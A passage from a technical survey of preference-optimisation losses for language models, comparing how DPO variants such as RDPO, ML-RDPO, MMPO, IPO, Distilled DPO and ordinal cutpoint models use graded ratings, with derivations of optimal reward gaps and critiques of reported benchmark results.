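The population optimum makes this plain. If a share p of annotators prefer A to B, and g now stands for A's rating minus B's, a vote for A has probability σ(d − (β/β₁) g) and a vote for B has one minus that. The loss is lowest at

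d = log( p/(1 − p) ) + (β/β₁) g.

Suppose the ratings are accurate and on the same scale as the rewards, so that g equals the log-odds of the votes. With β₁ = β, a true gap of 1 then becomes 2, because the same preference enters the loss twice, once through the votes and once through the rating. If the gap doubles on every pair, the effect is the same as lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 in plain DPO. In general, the gap grows by the factor 1 + β/β₁. Viano and colleagues allow for this in their theorem on RDPO by evaluating the policy on an objective with the smaller coefficient ββ₁/(β + β₁).

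Double counting is a bigger problem when the rating covers only part of what annotators care about. Suppose they value helpfulness and kindness equally, but the rating measures only helpfulness. A is more helpful than B by 1 and less kind by 1.5. The gap for A is therefore 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and annotators prefer B in 62 per cent of comparisons. RDPO with β₁ = β adds the helpfulness difference of 1 again, which changes the gap to +0.5 and favours A. A developer who wants extra helpfulness may welcome that result, but it isn't a better estimate of what the annotators prefer.

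### Signed and unsigned offsets

The sign of g matters in this derivation. If an annotator votes for B although A has the higher rating, the loss subtracts a negative number, which adds to B's gap over A. The two win probabilities sum to one only if g changes sign with the winner. Many strength-based offsets lack this property because they come from the vote itself. A stated strength has no sign, so whichever response wins gets a non-negative margin. The margins in Llama 2 and in the method of Khorasani and colleagues both work this way. The latter method turns strength grades 1, 2, 3 and so on into equally spaced margins by default.

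The two kinds of offset have a simple relation. Suppose annotators who vote for A attach a margin m_A to it, and those who vote for B attach m_B. The average slope of the loss is zero where

p σ(m_A − d) = (1 − p) σ(m_B + d).

Write m for the average of the two margins and δ for half their difference, (m_A − m_B)/2. The condition becomes

p σ(m − (d − δ)) = (1 − p) σ(m + (d − δ)),

which is the condition for a constant margin m with d − δ in place of d. The optimum is therefore the constant-margin optimum for m, plus δ. A signed rating has m_B = −m_A, so m is zero and only δ remains. Margins that are never negative have a positive m unless all of them are zero, and to that extent they inherit the distortion that a constant margin causes.

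If 70 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, the gap is 0.85 without margins. It rises to 1.43 if both groups attach a margin of 1, even though equal margins don't show which group felt more strongly. If A's supporters call A much better (margin 2) and B's supporters call B barely better (margin 0), the gap is 2.43. With the strengths reversed, it is 0.43. Unsigned margins can therefore convey strength, but only the difference between the two groups' margins adds information about direction. The following table shows a signed rating and an unsigned margin of the same size.

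| Share preferring A | Plain DPO | Rating favours A by 1 | Rating favours B by 1 | Margin of 1 for every winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1.85 | −0.15 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 3.20 | 1.20 | 3.10 |

ODPO's log offset also does not depend on which response wins. When the two scores are nearly equal, the offset is large and negative, and for a close vote this can shrink the gap to as little as half the log-odds.

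When each pair has only one label and that label always agrees with the rating, the distinction disappears. The offset then only determines how large the implicit reward margin grows before the gradient falls well below full strength.

### RIPO and ML-RDPO

RDPO needs no assumption about how the ratings arise, although it does assume Bradley–Terry for the votes. For developers who doubt Bradley–Terry, Viano and colleagues offer rating IPO (RIPO), which combines the same added reward with the squared loss of identity preference optimisation:

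( d − (β/β₁) g − ½ )².

RIPO's population optimum is d = (β/β₁) g + p − ½. The votes can move d by at most half a unit from the scaled rating gap, (β/β₁) g. Unlike RDPO, RIPO has a finite target on a single labelled pair, half a unit above the scaled rating gap.

Their third method treats the rating as a second measurement of one underlying reward. Maximum-likelihood RDPO (ML-RDPO) assumes that the observed rating gap follows a normal distribution around the true reward gap with variance V, and that rating and vote are independent once the prompt and the two responses are fixed. Multiplying the two likelihoods and taking minus the logarithm gives

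−log σ(d) + (g − d)²/(2V).

The first term is the DPO loss. The second regresses the gap on the rating, and some methods use it alone. Setting the average slope to zero gives d = g + V(p − σ(d)), so if the rating is accurate, the gap stays at its true value instead of doubling. The table compares the three methods when 70 per cent prefer A, which implies a gap of 0.85 under Bradley–Terry. The first two methods use β₁ = β.

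| Rating gap g | RDPO | RIPO | ML-RDPO, V = 1 | ML-RDPO, V = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.69 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2.85 | 2.20 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

The last column shows V = 1/100, the value Viano and colleagues chose for their main experiments. At that value the optimum is always within 0.01 of the rating gap, and the votes have practically no influence on it.

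ML-RDPO is easier to use than RDPO when some pairs lack ratings. Its loss has two separate terms, and a pair without a rating contributes only the first. RDPO requires a rating gap for every pair, so a developer would first have to train a model to predict the missing gaps.

### How ratings change the error bounds

Votes measure large gaps poorly. The worse response wins once in 149 comparisons at a gap of 5, and once in 404 at a gap of 6. A thousand votes would therefore contain about seven wins for the worse response at a gap of 5 and two or three at a gap of 6, which is barely enough to tell the two gaps apart. A rating can record the difference directly.

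This is the source of the exponential term in known error bounds for DPO. Let R be the largest possible reward and N the number of labelled pairs. The bound on the mean squared error of the reward gaps is proportional to

E_votes = R² exp(4R) log(|Π|/δ) / N,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Raising R by 1 multiplies the exponential factor by 55. Let E_ratings be the mean squared difference between the rating gaps and the true reward gaps. Viano and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β₁, RDPO's policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

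√( C · min(E_votes, E_ratings) ),

where C measures how far the responses of the policies in the class can differ from those in the dataset. The suitable choice is β/β₁ = E_votes/E_ratings. It weights each source by the inverse of its error, much as a statistician would combine two measurements of unequal precision.

Accurate ratings replace a bound that is exponential in R with one that doesn't depend on R. But E_votes shrinks as N grows and E_ratings doesn't, so this bound favours ratings on small datasets and votes once there are enough comparisons. Llama 3's developers similarly found that the benefit of the margin faded with more data.

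The bound for ML-RDPO keeps improving with N even when the ratings are noisy. It replaces the exponential factor with R² + V, which is only polynomial in R. The bound assumes that ratings are right on average. If a rater consistently overrates long answers, more data will not average that error out, and the theorem no longer applies.

In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) obtained a similar improvement by using how long people take to choose. In the decision model they adopt, quick choices indicate strong preferences. For linear reward functions, they show that the error of ordinary preference learning grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth. Signals other than explicit ratings can therefore help if they still distinguish large gaps when the votes are almost unanimous.

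Viano and colleagues also present the RDPO theorem as a guarantee against bad ratings. When E_ratings is large, the minimum is E_votes, the same order of error as in DPO. They conclude that for any quality of ratings, some β₁ makes RDPO at least as good as DPO. This is trivially true, because a very large β₁ removes the offset, but the theorem compares only upper bounds and ignores constant factors. It also requires setting β₁ based on E_ratings, which nobody can know without the true rewards.

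Both theorems assume that the votes follow Bradley–Terry and that the policy class can represent the optimum for every bounded reward. The bounds therefore describe better estimation when these assumptions hold, and do not cover the deeper problems of a wrong comparison model or a policy class that is too narrow.

### Training on GPT-4's ratings

In their experiments, Viano and colleagues took both ratings and labels from GPT-4's scores in the binarised version of UltraFeedback, so the data contain no human judgements. They trained versions of Zephyr-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B that had already been fine-tuned on example answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

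RDPO had the highest win rate on Arena-Hard for all three models (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama) and came second or third on AlpacaEval. There, ML-RDPO was best for Zephyr and Mistral, and RPO, which uses ratings as soft targets, was best for Llama. Methods that used only labels or only ratings, including DPO, SimPO and Distilled DPO (the regression term of ML-RDPO alone), did worse throughout.

Viano and colleagues chose β₁ and V on Zephyr and kept them for the other two models. The table gives the AlpacaEval results of that search, with standard errors of 0.5 to 1.5 points. The figures are presumably win rates against GPT-4, not against the starting model as the paper's heading says, because the starting model itself scores 15.1.

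| RDPO: β₁ (offset per rating point) | Win rate (%) | ML-RDPO: V | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.1) | 11.7 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 1/10 (1) | 23.4 | 1/10 | 17.7 |
| 1/40 (4) | 17.8 | 1/50 | 19.1 |
| 1/100 (10) | 16.0 | 1/100 | 23.5 |
| 1/125 (12.5) | 15.2 | 1/200 | 19.6 |

In the first row, β₁ = 1 makes the offset a tenth of the rating gap, so the loss is close to plain DPO, and training left the model worse than it began. Plain DPO may have had the same problem, since most methods ran with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Viano and colleagues tried five values of β₁ for RDPO, but for these models they report no runs of DPO with a tuned β or with a constant offset equal to RDPO's average.

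The scores at the bottom of the RDPO column may decline because a very large offset per rating point makes training push almost equally hard on weak and strong preferences until the gaps have become very large. With an offset of 12.5 per point, the initial push on the gap is almost exactly 1 for both a one-point and a four-point difference in rating. With an offset of 1 per point, the pushes are 0.73 and 0.98.

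ML-RDPO's lead over Distilled DPO is hard to attribute to the labels. At V = 1/100 the two losses have almost the same optimum, and the regression term dominates unless the model's implicit reward gap is already within about 0.01 of the rating gap. The training settings also differed, since Viano and colleagues lowered the learning rate for Distilled DPO to 10⁻⁷ to get good results. In addition, ML-RDPO's likelihood assumes that the rating gap and the winner are independent, but in these data the same GPT-4 scores determine both. Viano and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in the proof for RDPO and use a more general argument to handle it, but that argument doesn't remove the assumption from ML-RDPO's likelihood.

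In a robustness test on Llama, the scores of winner and loser were swapped in 10 or 30 per cent of the pairs. RDPO was almost unaffected with β₁ = 1/10 but deteriorated quickly with β₁ = 1/40. Random noise in the ratings gave similar results on all three models. Swapping only the scores is a lenient test because the labels stay correct. If the ratings differ by two points, swapping them changes the offset from 2 to −2 and reduces the initial push from 0.88 to 0.12, but the push is still towards the winner. In real UltraFeedback data, a GPT-4 error large enough to reverse the scores would reverse the label as well.

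In the test with missing ratings, ML-RDPO on Mistral did better than DPO even when only half of the pairs had a rating.

Gains were larger on SmolLM2, a family of much smaller models, for which Viano and colleagues tuned the competing methods again. RDPO won more than 90 per cent of comparisons with the starting model at all three sizes. It was third behind RPO and RIPO at 135 million parameters, about level with them at 360 million and clearly ahead of every other method at 1.7 billion. The best β₁ for the largest model was 0.005, a twentieth of the best value for Zephyr. In the theory, β₁ depends on how accurate the ratings are compared with the votes, not on the size of the model. Viano and colleagues suggest that the theory doesn't predict an effect of size because it leaves out optimisation. In practice β₁ seems to work at least partly as a training setting, so its best value is weak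 evidence of how reliable GPT-4's ratings are.

Viano and colleagues begin by objecting that a binary label can't show whether both responses are good, both are bad, or one is good and the other bad. Their losses wouldn't resolve this even with perfect ratings, because they use only the difference between the two ratings. A pair rated 9 and 8 gets the same offset as a pair rated 2 and 1. They leave the use of the individual ratings to future work.

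## Graded labels as soft targets, weights, regression targets and ordered categories

An offset makes training push harder on a strong preference, but it never reduces a reward gap that has grown too wide for a weak one. Other losses use the grade outside the logistic function, as a probability to fit, a weight on the pair, or a target value for the gap. Ordinal models give each grade its own probability, much as tie models do for a tie.

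### Soft targets

Plain DPO treats every label as if the winner would win every time. A soft target replaces that certainty with a probability t:

−t log σ(d) − (1 − t) log σ(−d).

This is the average DPO loss over a crowd of annotators, with t in place of the share who prefer the winner, so the population optimum is

d = log( t / (1 − t) ).

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 as example targets for a four-grade scale. These correspond to gaps of 0.62, 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94. If the gap on a pair with the weakest grade has reached 3, this loss pulls it back down.

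Soft targets can count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer A, and the developer sets t = 0.7 for the chosen response in every vote, including the votes for B. The average target for A is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the gap settles at 0.32 instead of 0.85. The method therefore suits data with one combined label per pair better than data with a separate row for each vote.

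*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO; Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) calculates the target from scores. If the winner outscores the loser by m, the target is t = σ(γm), where γ is a coefficient tuned on validation data. The optimum is d = γm, where the policy has changed the log-odds of the two responses by γm/β. Doubling γ therefore has the same effect on the target policy as halving β.

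Kim and colleagues took scores from GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback and from SHP, a dataset of Reddit users' votes on replies to posts. They tested the models on MT-Bench and on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs with a known better response. A DPO model's score on RewardBench depends only on whether d has the right sign.

| Model and data | MT-Bench: before / DPO / MMPO | RewardBench: DPO / MMPO |
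|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 / 6.09 / 6.10 | 59.4 / 62.3 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 / 7.40 / 7.53 | 73.0 / 75.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | not given / 7.41 / 7.58 | 71.8 / 72.7 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 / 5.13 / 5.57 | not given |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 / 6.49 / 7.23 | not given |

MMPO was ahead in every row. Its lead was largest on the human votes, where plain DPO made the 7B model worse than it had been before preference training. MMPO's lead on RewardBench did not hold for safety prompts, where the 7B DPO model scored 73.7 against MMPO's 71.1.

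The study also tests conservative DPO, a control that most work on offsets lacks. It uses a constant soft target, lowering every target from 1 by the same amount. With Gemma 7B on UltraFeedback, it scored 7.12 on MT-Bench whether the amount was 0.1 or 0.2, below plain DPO's 7.40. Softening all labels equally did not improve on plain DPO, so the variation in targets between pairs seems to have helped.

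Another control suggests that MMPO's lead of 0.13 on UltraFeedback may be chance. When Kim and colleagues removed the 6 per cent of pairs with equal scores, plain DPO fell by 0.47, from 7.40 to 6.93. Those pairs have arbitrary labels, so dropping them should do little harm. MMPO's lead of 0.74 on SHP is harder to dismiss, although filtering out close pairs also improved plain DPO there.

For pairs without scores, Kim and colleagues suggest estimating m from how similar the two texts are, reasoning that similar responses are probably close in quality. The differences between GPT-4's scores tend to grow as similarity falls, but with a lot of scatter. The estimate would fail badly on two solutions to an arithmetic problem that differ only in the final digit.

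### Geometric averaging

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) starts from the same probability but uses it differently. It replaces the winner's likelihood with a weighted geometric average of both responses' likelihoods, with exponents t and 1 − t, and does the reverse for the loser. After taking logarithms, most of this cancels and the loss becomes

−log σ( (2t − 1) d ).

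The paper motivates geometric averaging by arguing that a soft target of t = 0.5 forces the two likelihoods into balance even though the pair contains no preference to learn. More exactly, the soft target restores the reference policy's odds, which need not be even. Under geometric averaging, such a pair has no effect on training because the factor 2t − 1 is zero.

For any t above one half, however, this loss has no finite optimum on a single label. It behaves like Bradley–Terry with a noise scale of 1/(2t − 1) for each pair, and a noisier pair needs a wider gap to reach the same win probability. At d = 0 the upward push on d is 0.45 for t = 0.95 and only 0.05 for t = 0.55. At d = 5 the weak preference gets the larger push, 0.038 compared with 0.010 for the strong one. Long enough training would give weak preferences the widest gaps, so the loss relies on early stopping.

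The paper compares the two approaches in a small simulation with 100 possible actions. The reward rises linearly across them, and the training data have two peaks, one of them in a region of low reward. The soft-target loss fitted the preference probabilities accurately, but the resulting policy still had its highest peak among the low-reward actions. Plain DPO and geometric averaging moved the probability towards high-reward actions. The paper calls the soft-target result a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text.

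A simpler interpretation is that, with accurate rewards, a peak at low reward is the correct solution for that strength of KL penalty, because the policy was the data distribution multiplied by exp(reward). The other two losses moved the peak by exaggerating the rewards. A developer who wants a peak at higher reward can keep the accurate rewards and lower β.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reports consistent improvements over the existing losses in experiments on summaries, dialogue and planning with soft labels from Google's PaLM 2-L, especially where most labels were moderately confident. The runs with geometric averaging used a larger β than plain DPO to restore the strength of the updates on clear pairs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

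### Weights

The simplest use of a grade is to multiply the loss by it:

−w log σ(d).

Wang and colleagues introduced this loss as scaled Bradley–Terry, with w = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They point out that it amounts to repeating strong pairs in the data. If a share p of annotators prefer A with weight w_A, and the rest prefer B with weight w_B, the population optimum is

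d = log( p w_A / ((1 − p) w_B) ).

If all votes have equal weight, the weights cancel and the optimum is the same as for plain DPO. If 70 per cent prefer A and their votes weigh three times as much as the others, the optimal gap in implicit reward between A and B rises from 0.85 to 1.95. If the minority's votes weigh three times as much instead, the gap falls to −0.25, so a strongly convinced minority outvotes a mild majority. Whether it should depends on what the policy is for, but using this loss implicitly decides the question.

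When a pair has only one label, weighting it changes only the size of its gradient, and the gap still has no finite optimum. Weights matter most when the model cannot fit all the pairs at once, because training then sacrifices the fit on weak preferences first.

Wang and colleagues compared plain, margin and scaled losses on their own human labels, the 6,766 training pairs of HelpSteer2-Preference. The margin loss subtracts 1, 2 or 3 from the reward gap, depending on the grade. They trained reward models first from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then from a model already trained to predict each response's helpfulness rating. The table gives the models' RewardBench scores.

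| Loss | Reward model from scratch | Reward model trained on ratings first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss was best in both columns. With about 3,000 test pairs, a score near 92 has a standard error of at least half a point, so a lead of 1.2 is encouraging but not conclusive. The category scores vary more than the totals. In training from scratch, the scaled loss beat the plain one by 3.2 points on hard chat prompts and 2.7 on safety, but scored 1.9 points lower on reasoning. The model trained on ratings alone scored 93.0, and only the scaled loss improved on it. Wang and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons work about equally well, provided that the loss for comparisons accounts for preference strength.

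In their DPO experiments, the differences almost disappear. The table shows results for the same three losses with d as the gap. Brackets show the standard error for AlpacaEval 2 and the approximate 95 per cent interval for Arena-Hard.

| Policy | β | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 8.22 | 38.1 (0.9) | 55.7 |
| Plain DPO | 0.01 | 8.66 | 40.4 (1.7) | 52.8 (±2.7) |
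| Margin DPO | 0.001 | 8.58 | 41.1 (1.7) | 52.6 (±2.8) |
| Scaled DPO | 0.001 | 8.74 | 41.0 (1.7) | 52.9 (±2.8) |

Wang and colleagues say that scaled DPO performed best and that this shows the importance of modelling preference strength. Only its MT-Bench score supports this, and they also used MT-Bench to choose checkpoints. On the other two tests, the differences between the three losses are well within the margin of error, and all three losses lowered the Arena-Hard score. Reinforcement learning with their best reward model, trained with the scaled loss, reached 57.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 85.0 on Arena-Hard. The human grades may therefore have been more useful in the reward model than in DPO, although that comparison also changes the training method.

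The small β helps explain why the DPO results are similar. At β = 0.001, raising the log-odds between two responses by 50 raises the gap d by only 0.05. Because d stays close to zero, it can't reach margins of 1, 2 or 3, and the margins only weight each pair's gradient by about 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Margin DPO therefore weights the pairs in the ratio 1 : 1.2 : 1.3, while scaled DPO, which sets no target for d, weights them 1 : 2 : 3.

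### Regression and the problem of unbounded gaps

Under Bradley–Terry, if one response always beats another, its reward must be infinitely higher. Azar and colleagues raised this as an objection to DPO when they proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO). If every label on a pair agrees, the policy that minimises the DPO loss gives the losing response a probability of zero. The KL penalty in the original objective was supposed to prevent this, but it can do so only when the reward is finite.

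Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this result for whole datasets in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Every minimiser of the DPO loss then has an infinite gap on every pair, whatever the value of β. A larger β slows the approach to this solution but doesn't change it.

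The loss reaches its minimum when all the losers have zero probability and the winners have any probability above zero, so some of the minimising policies put almost all their probability on responses that are not in the training data. Real networks share parameters between responses, and training usually stops early, but Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumptions are closer to practice than they look, because a language model has billions of parameters and is trained on only a few labels per pair.

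Kim and colleagues observed something similar on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The average gap of their 7B DPO model grew gradually for two epochs and then rose sharply in the third, while its MT-Bench score fell. With MMPO the gap stayed moderate and the score improved in the third epoch.

A margin does not cure the problem, because it only makes the upward push fade later, without ever reversing it. What helps is a target that the gap can overshoot. A soft target below 1 provides one, and so does IPO's squared loss:

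(d − ½)².

If a share p of annotators prefer A, the average slope of the loss is zero when the gap d equals p − ½. Unanimous votes for A therefore give a gap of ½, and β again limits how far the policy moves from the reference. The policy multiplies the reference odds of A against B by 148 at β = 0.1 and by 1.65 at β = 1, whereas under plain DPO both factors would be infinite.

A policy trained with IPO, like one trained with SimPO, can still reach the target gap while making both responses less likely. Ordinary IPO also uses the same target for every labelled pair, so it ignores any stated strength of preference. In the MMPO experiments with Gemma 7B, IPO scored 6.50 on MT-Bench, below both plain DPO and the starting model, which suggests that bounding the gap is not enough to produce good answers.

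Strength enters if each pair has its own target. With a soft label t, IPO's target becomes t − ½, which ranges from 0 to ½. Fisch and colleagues use an explicit reward model instead. They train it on the preferences, compute the rewards r̂ of all the responses once, and then minimise

( d − (r̂_w − r̂_l) )².

This regression is Distilled DPO, which is also one term of ML-RDPO. The optimum is the reward model's gap, or the average target if a pair has several. The loss doesn't need a label for which response won, so the developer can add any pairs that the reward model can score. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs are sufficiently varied, the minimiser is the same policy that RLHF would reach with that reward model.

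The method moves the problem of unbounded gaps to the reward model, which learns from the same one-sided labels. Fisch and colleagues reply that a separate reward model is easier to regularise and inspect than the rewards implied by a policy. Their cautious variant trains the policy against a family of plausible reward models and maximises the worst-case improvement. Their methods performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data. When the data was deliberately biased, they did significantly better, especially the cautious variant.

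Soft targets and regression can have their optimum at the same gap d, but they push d differently when it is away from that optimum. The table shows the upward push on d for each loss, with a minus sign for a downward push. The first number in each cell is for "slightly better" and the second for "much better". The soft labels are 0.65 and 0.95, the weights are 1 and 3, and the regression targets are 0.62 and 2.94. The regression figures use half the squared loss.

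| Gap d | Soft target | Geometric averaging | Weight | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 / 0.45 | 0.15 / 0.45 | 0.50 / 1.50 | 0.62 / 2.94 |
| 1 | −0.08 / 0.22 | 0.13 / 0.26 | 0.27 / 0.81 | −0.38 / 1.94 |
| 3 | −0.30 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.14 | −2.38 / −0.06 |

The gradient of a soft-target loss with respect to the reward gap never exceeds 1 in size, whereas the gradient of a regression loss grows in proportion to the distance from the target. Regression therefore learns faster when the targets are right, but is more easily thrown off by a few badly wrong ones. Both methods require the developer to decide in advance what reward gap each grade represents, and even spacing is only the default.

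### Ordered categories

An ordinal likelihood can learn those gaps from the data. Afsharrad and colleagues assume that an annotator perceives the reward difference plus a logistic error, as in the random utility model, and reports the interval into which the result falls. The boundaries between intervals are cutpoints. With three grades on each side, a tie in the middle and cutpoints c₁ < c₂ < c₃ mirrored around zero, the probabilities are

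P(A much better) = σ(d − c₃)
P(A better) = σ(c₃ − d) − σ(c₂ − d)
P(A slightly better) = σ(c₂ − d) − σ(c₁ − d)
P(tie) = σ(c₁ − d) − σ(−c₁ − d),

and the same formulas with −d for d give the grades in favour of B. The intervals cover the whole line, so the seven probabilities sum to one. Training minimises −log P of the reported grade and adjusts the cutpoints along with the rewards.

With a single cutpoint, only a win, a tie and a loss remain, and the probabilities are those of Rao and Kupper with α = c₁. Rao–Kupper is therefore the three-category case of this cumulative model. Davidson's model is the three-category case of another family, the adjacent-category models, which describe the odds between neighbouring grades. From Davidson's formulas,

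log( P(win) / P(tie) ) = d/2 − log(2ν)
log( P(tie) / P(loss) ) = d/2 + log(2ν).

The log-odds of each grade against the one below it change with d at the same rate. On a longer scale, the same rule would make the optimal d depend only on the average grade, once the constants are fixed, but in the cumulative model it depends on how the grades are distributed around the cutpoints. The statistician Alan Agresti applied both families of models to graded comparisons in 1992.

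The cumulative likelihood also shows what a margin loss leaves out. For a grade whose interval runs from a to b, the loss splits into

−log σ(d − a) − log σ(b − d) − log(1 − exp(a − b)).

The first term is the margin loss from Llama 2 with m = a, which pushes the winner's lead above a. The second term pushes the lead below b, and the third keeps the two cutpoints from merging. With fixed cutpoints, the optimal lead for one label is the midpoint, (a + b)/2. If the cutpoints were 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the optimal lead would be 1 for "slightly better" and 2.25 for "better". Khorasani and colleagues accordingly describe their own margin losses as substitutes that model exceeding a threshold, and say that an exact model of the grades would need category boundaries.

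The top grade has no upper boundary, so its loss is exactly a margin loss and its gap is unbounded. The IPO paper's objection therefore still applies to pairs with a single "much better" label. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every gap lies inside its proper interval, multiplying all the rewards and cutpoints by the same factor above 1 always lowers the loss, so they can keep growing. They add a penalty on the squared cutpoints, which they say ensures a finite solution. The penalty restrains the cutpoints, but the gaps on top-grade pairs can still grow without limit unless something else restrains them.

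The second loss, the all-threshold loss, adds a logistic penalty for every cutpoint on the wrong side of the gap. The loss is therefore larger when a "much better" pair is predicted to be a tie than when it is predicted to be "better", because more cutpoints are on the wrong side. The terms do not form a probability model. The printed formula also contains an error, because it assigns "slightly better" for the first response to the tie interval but "slightly better" for the second response to its own interval. The experiments may have used the correct version.

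Afsharrad and colleagues show that the cutpoints must be symmetric if swapping the two responses reverses the grade. They also tried a version with six free cutpoints, citing human biases such as loss aversion. Since the order of two responses is usually arbitrary, free cutpoints would most naturally model a bias towards one position. HelpSteer2-Preference annotators favoured the second response 41.6 per cent of the time and the first 36.5 per cent, although Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

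### The ordinal experiments

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models, not policies, on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table gives average RewardBench scores in per cent.

| Model and data | Margin | Scaled | Soft target | Ordinal, symmetric | Ordinal, free cutpoints | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, HelpSteer2 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
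| Zephyr 7B, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama 8B, HelpSteer3 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| Mistral 7B, HelpSteer3 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| Zephyr 7B, HelpSteer3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 67.4 |

Across the six rows, the symmetric ordinal loss beat the scaled loss by an average of 1.8 points, the margin loss by 3.1 and soft targets by 4.7, and it came first in three rows. On RM-Bench, a second test, it came first in four of six, with average leads of 1.0 to 3.9 points. This makes it the most reliable choice in the study, but not by much. Soft targets were the worst method for Mistral on HelpSteer2 and the best for Zephyr, which is a fine-tuned Mistral, so the differences between single runs are large. The table has no column for plain Bradley–Terry, so it cannot show whether the grades helped.

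A separate analysis includes the plain model, which made 433 errors on RewardBench when trained with Llama on HelpSteer2, against 282 for the symmetric ordinal model. The average reward gap on those errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50, which Afsharrad and colleagues present as an 87 per cent reduction in the severity of errors. But the penalty on the cutpoints shrinks the whole reward scale, so it reduces the gaps on errors along with all the others. The gaps on errors would have to be compared with the typical gap on correct rankings. The count of 282 is also hard to reconcile with the table, since it implies an error rate of 9.4 per cent for a model that averages 84.3.

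An ordinal model can predict the grade, which a ranking test does not measure. On 448 test pairs, the symmetric model predicted the exact grade for 29.7 per cent and came within one grade for 72.5 per cent. (The figure of about 85 per cent in the paper's introduction comes from validation data.) Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted cutpoints to the gaps of already trained margin, scaled and soft-target models, and the best of these came within one grade for 48.7 per cent.

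That baseline is weaker than it should be. In HelpSteer2-Preference, about 22 per cent of combined labels are ties and 33 per cent are "slightly better" in either direction. If the test pairs have a similar mix, always guessing "tie" would be within one grade 55 per cent of the time, more often than any of the three fitted models. The cutpoints fitted on training pairs transferred poorly to new ones, possibly because eight epochs of training had inflated the gaps on the training pairs. The ordinal model beats the constant guess, so it has learned something about strength, but its advantage is smaller than it appears.

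The ordinal likelihood also models a label of zero as one person's impression that two responses are nearly equal, whereas in HelpSteer2-Preference a zero means that several annotators' grades roughly cancelled out.

Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted the labels. Replacing a quarter of them with random ones did no visible harm. When they shifted every grade by one level, RewardBench scores stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 on clean data. They credit the learned cutpoints with absorbing the shift. Another explanation is that the difference between neighbouring grades contributes little to ranking accuracy.

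Afsharrad and colleagues wrote out both losses for DPO, with d in place of the reward difference, but did not test them. Some of their reward-model results may not carry over, because a reward model can widen its gaps freely, while a small β tends to keep DPO's gaps close to zero. Learned cutpoints could also move closer to zero, but the logistic error would stay the same size, so if all the gaps stayed within 0.1 of zero, the model would give every pair nearly the same grade probabilities.

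## Strength, confidence and noise: what a graded label measures

The ordinal models estimate where annotators separate "slightly better" from "better", but they assume that judgements are equally noisy on every prompt. Like offsets and soft targets, they also assume that a grade measures how much better one response is. A grade may instead reflect how sure the annotator is, or how many other annotators would agree.

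The size of a quality difference, an annotator's confidence in it and the agreement among annotators often don't match. If two answers differ only in one misspelt word, the difference in quality is small, but the annotator can be certain of it and nearly everyone will agree. If one of two long proofs has a fatal error in a step that few people can check, the difference is large, but the annotator may be unsure and the votes may split. Annotators comparing two jokes may all be certain that one is far funnier, but split evenly over which one.

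The Bradley–Terry model represents strength, confidence and noise with a single number, the reward gap, which it sets by how often annotators agree. If 97 per cent of annotators prefer the correct spelling, the gap is 3.48. If 60 per cent prefer the sound proof, the gap is 0.41, so a spelling mistake counts more than eight times as much as a fatal error in a proof. Graded labels could correct this if they measure the difference in quality, but would repeat it if they measure annotators' confidence.

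### What votes leave undetermined

With a noise scale q, the first response wins with probability σ((r₁ − r₂)/q). Suppose the reward difference and the scale are both 2 on a noisy prompt and both 1 on a quiet prompt. The better response wins with probability σ(1) = 0.73 on each, and plain DPO learns a reward gap of 1 for both. But the KL-regularised objective trades off the reward difference itself against drift from the reference. On the noisy prompt, DPO therefore changes the policy's log-odds only half as much as the true rewards justify.

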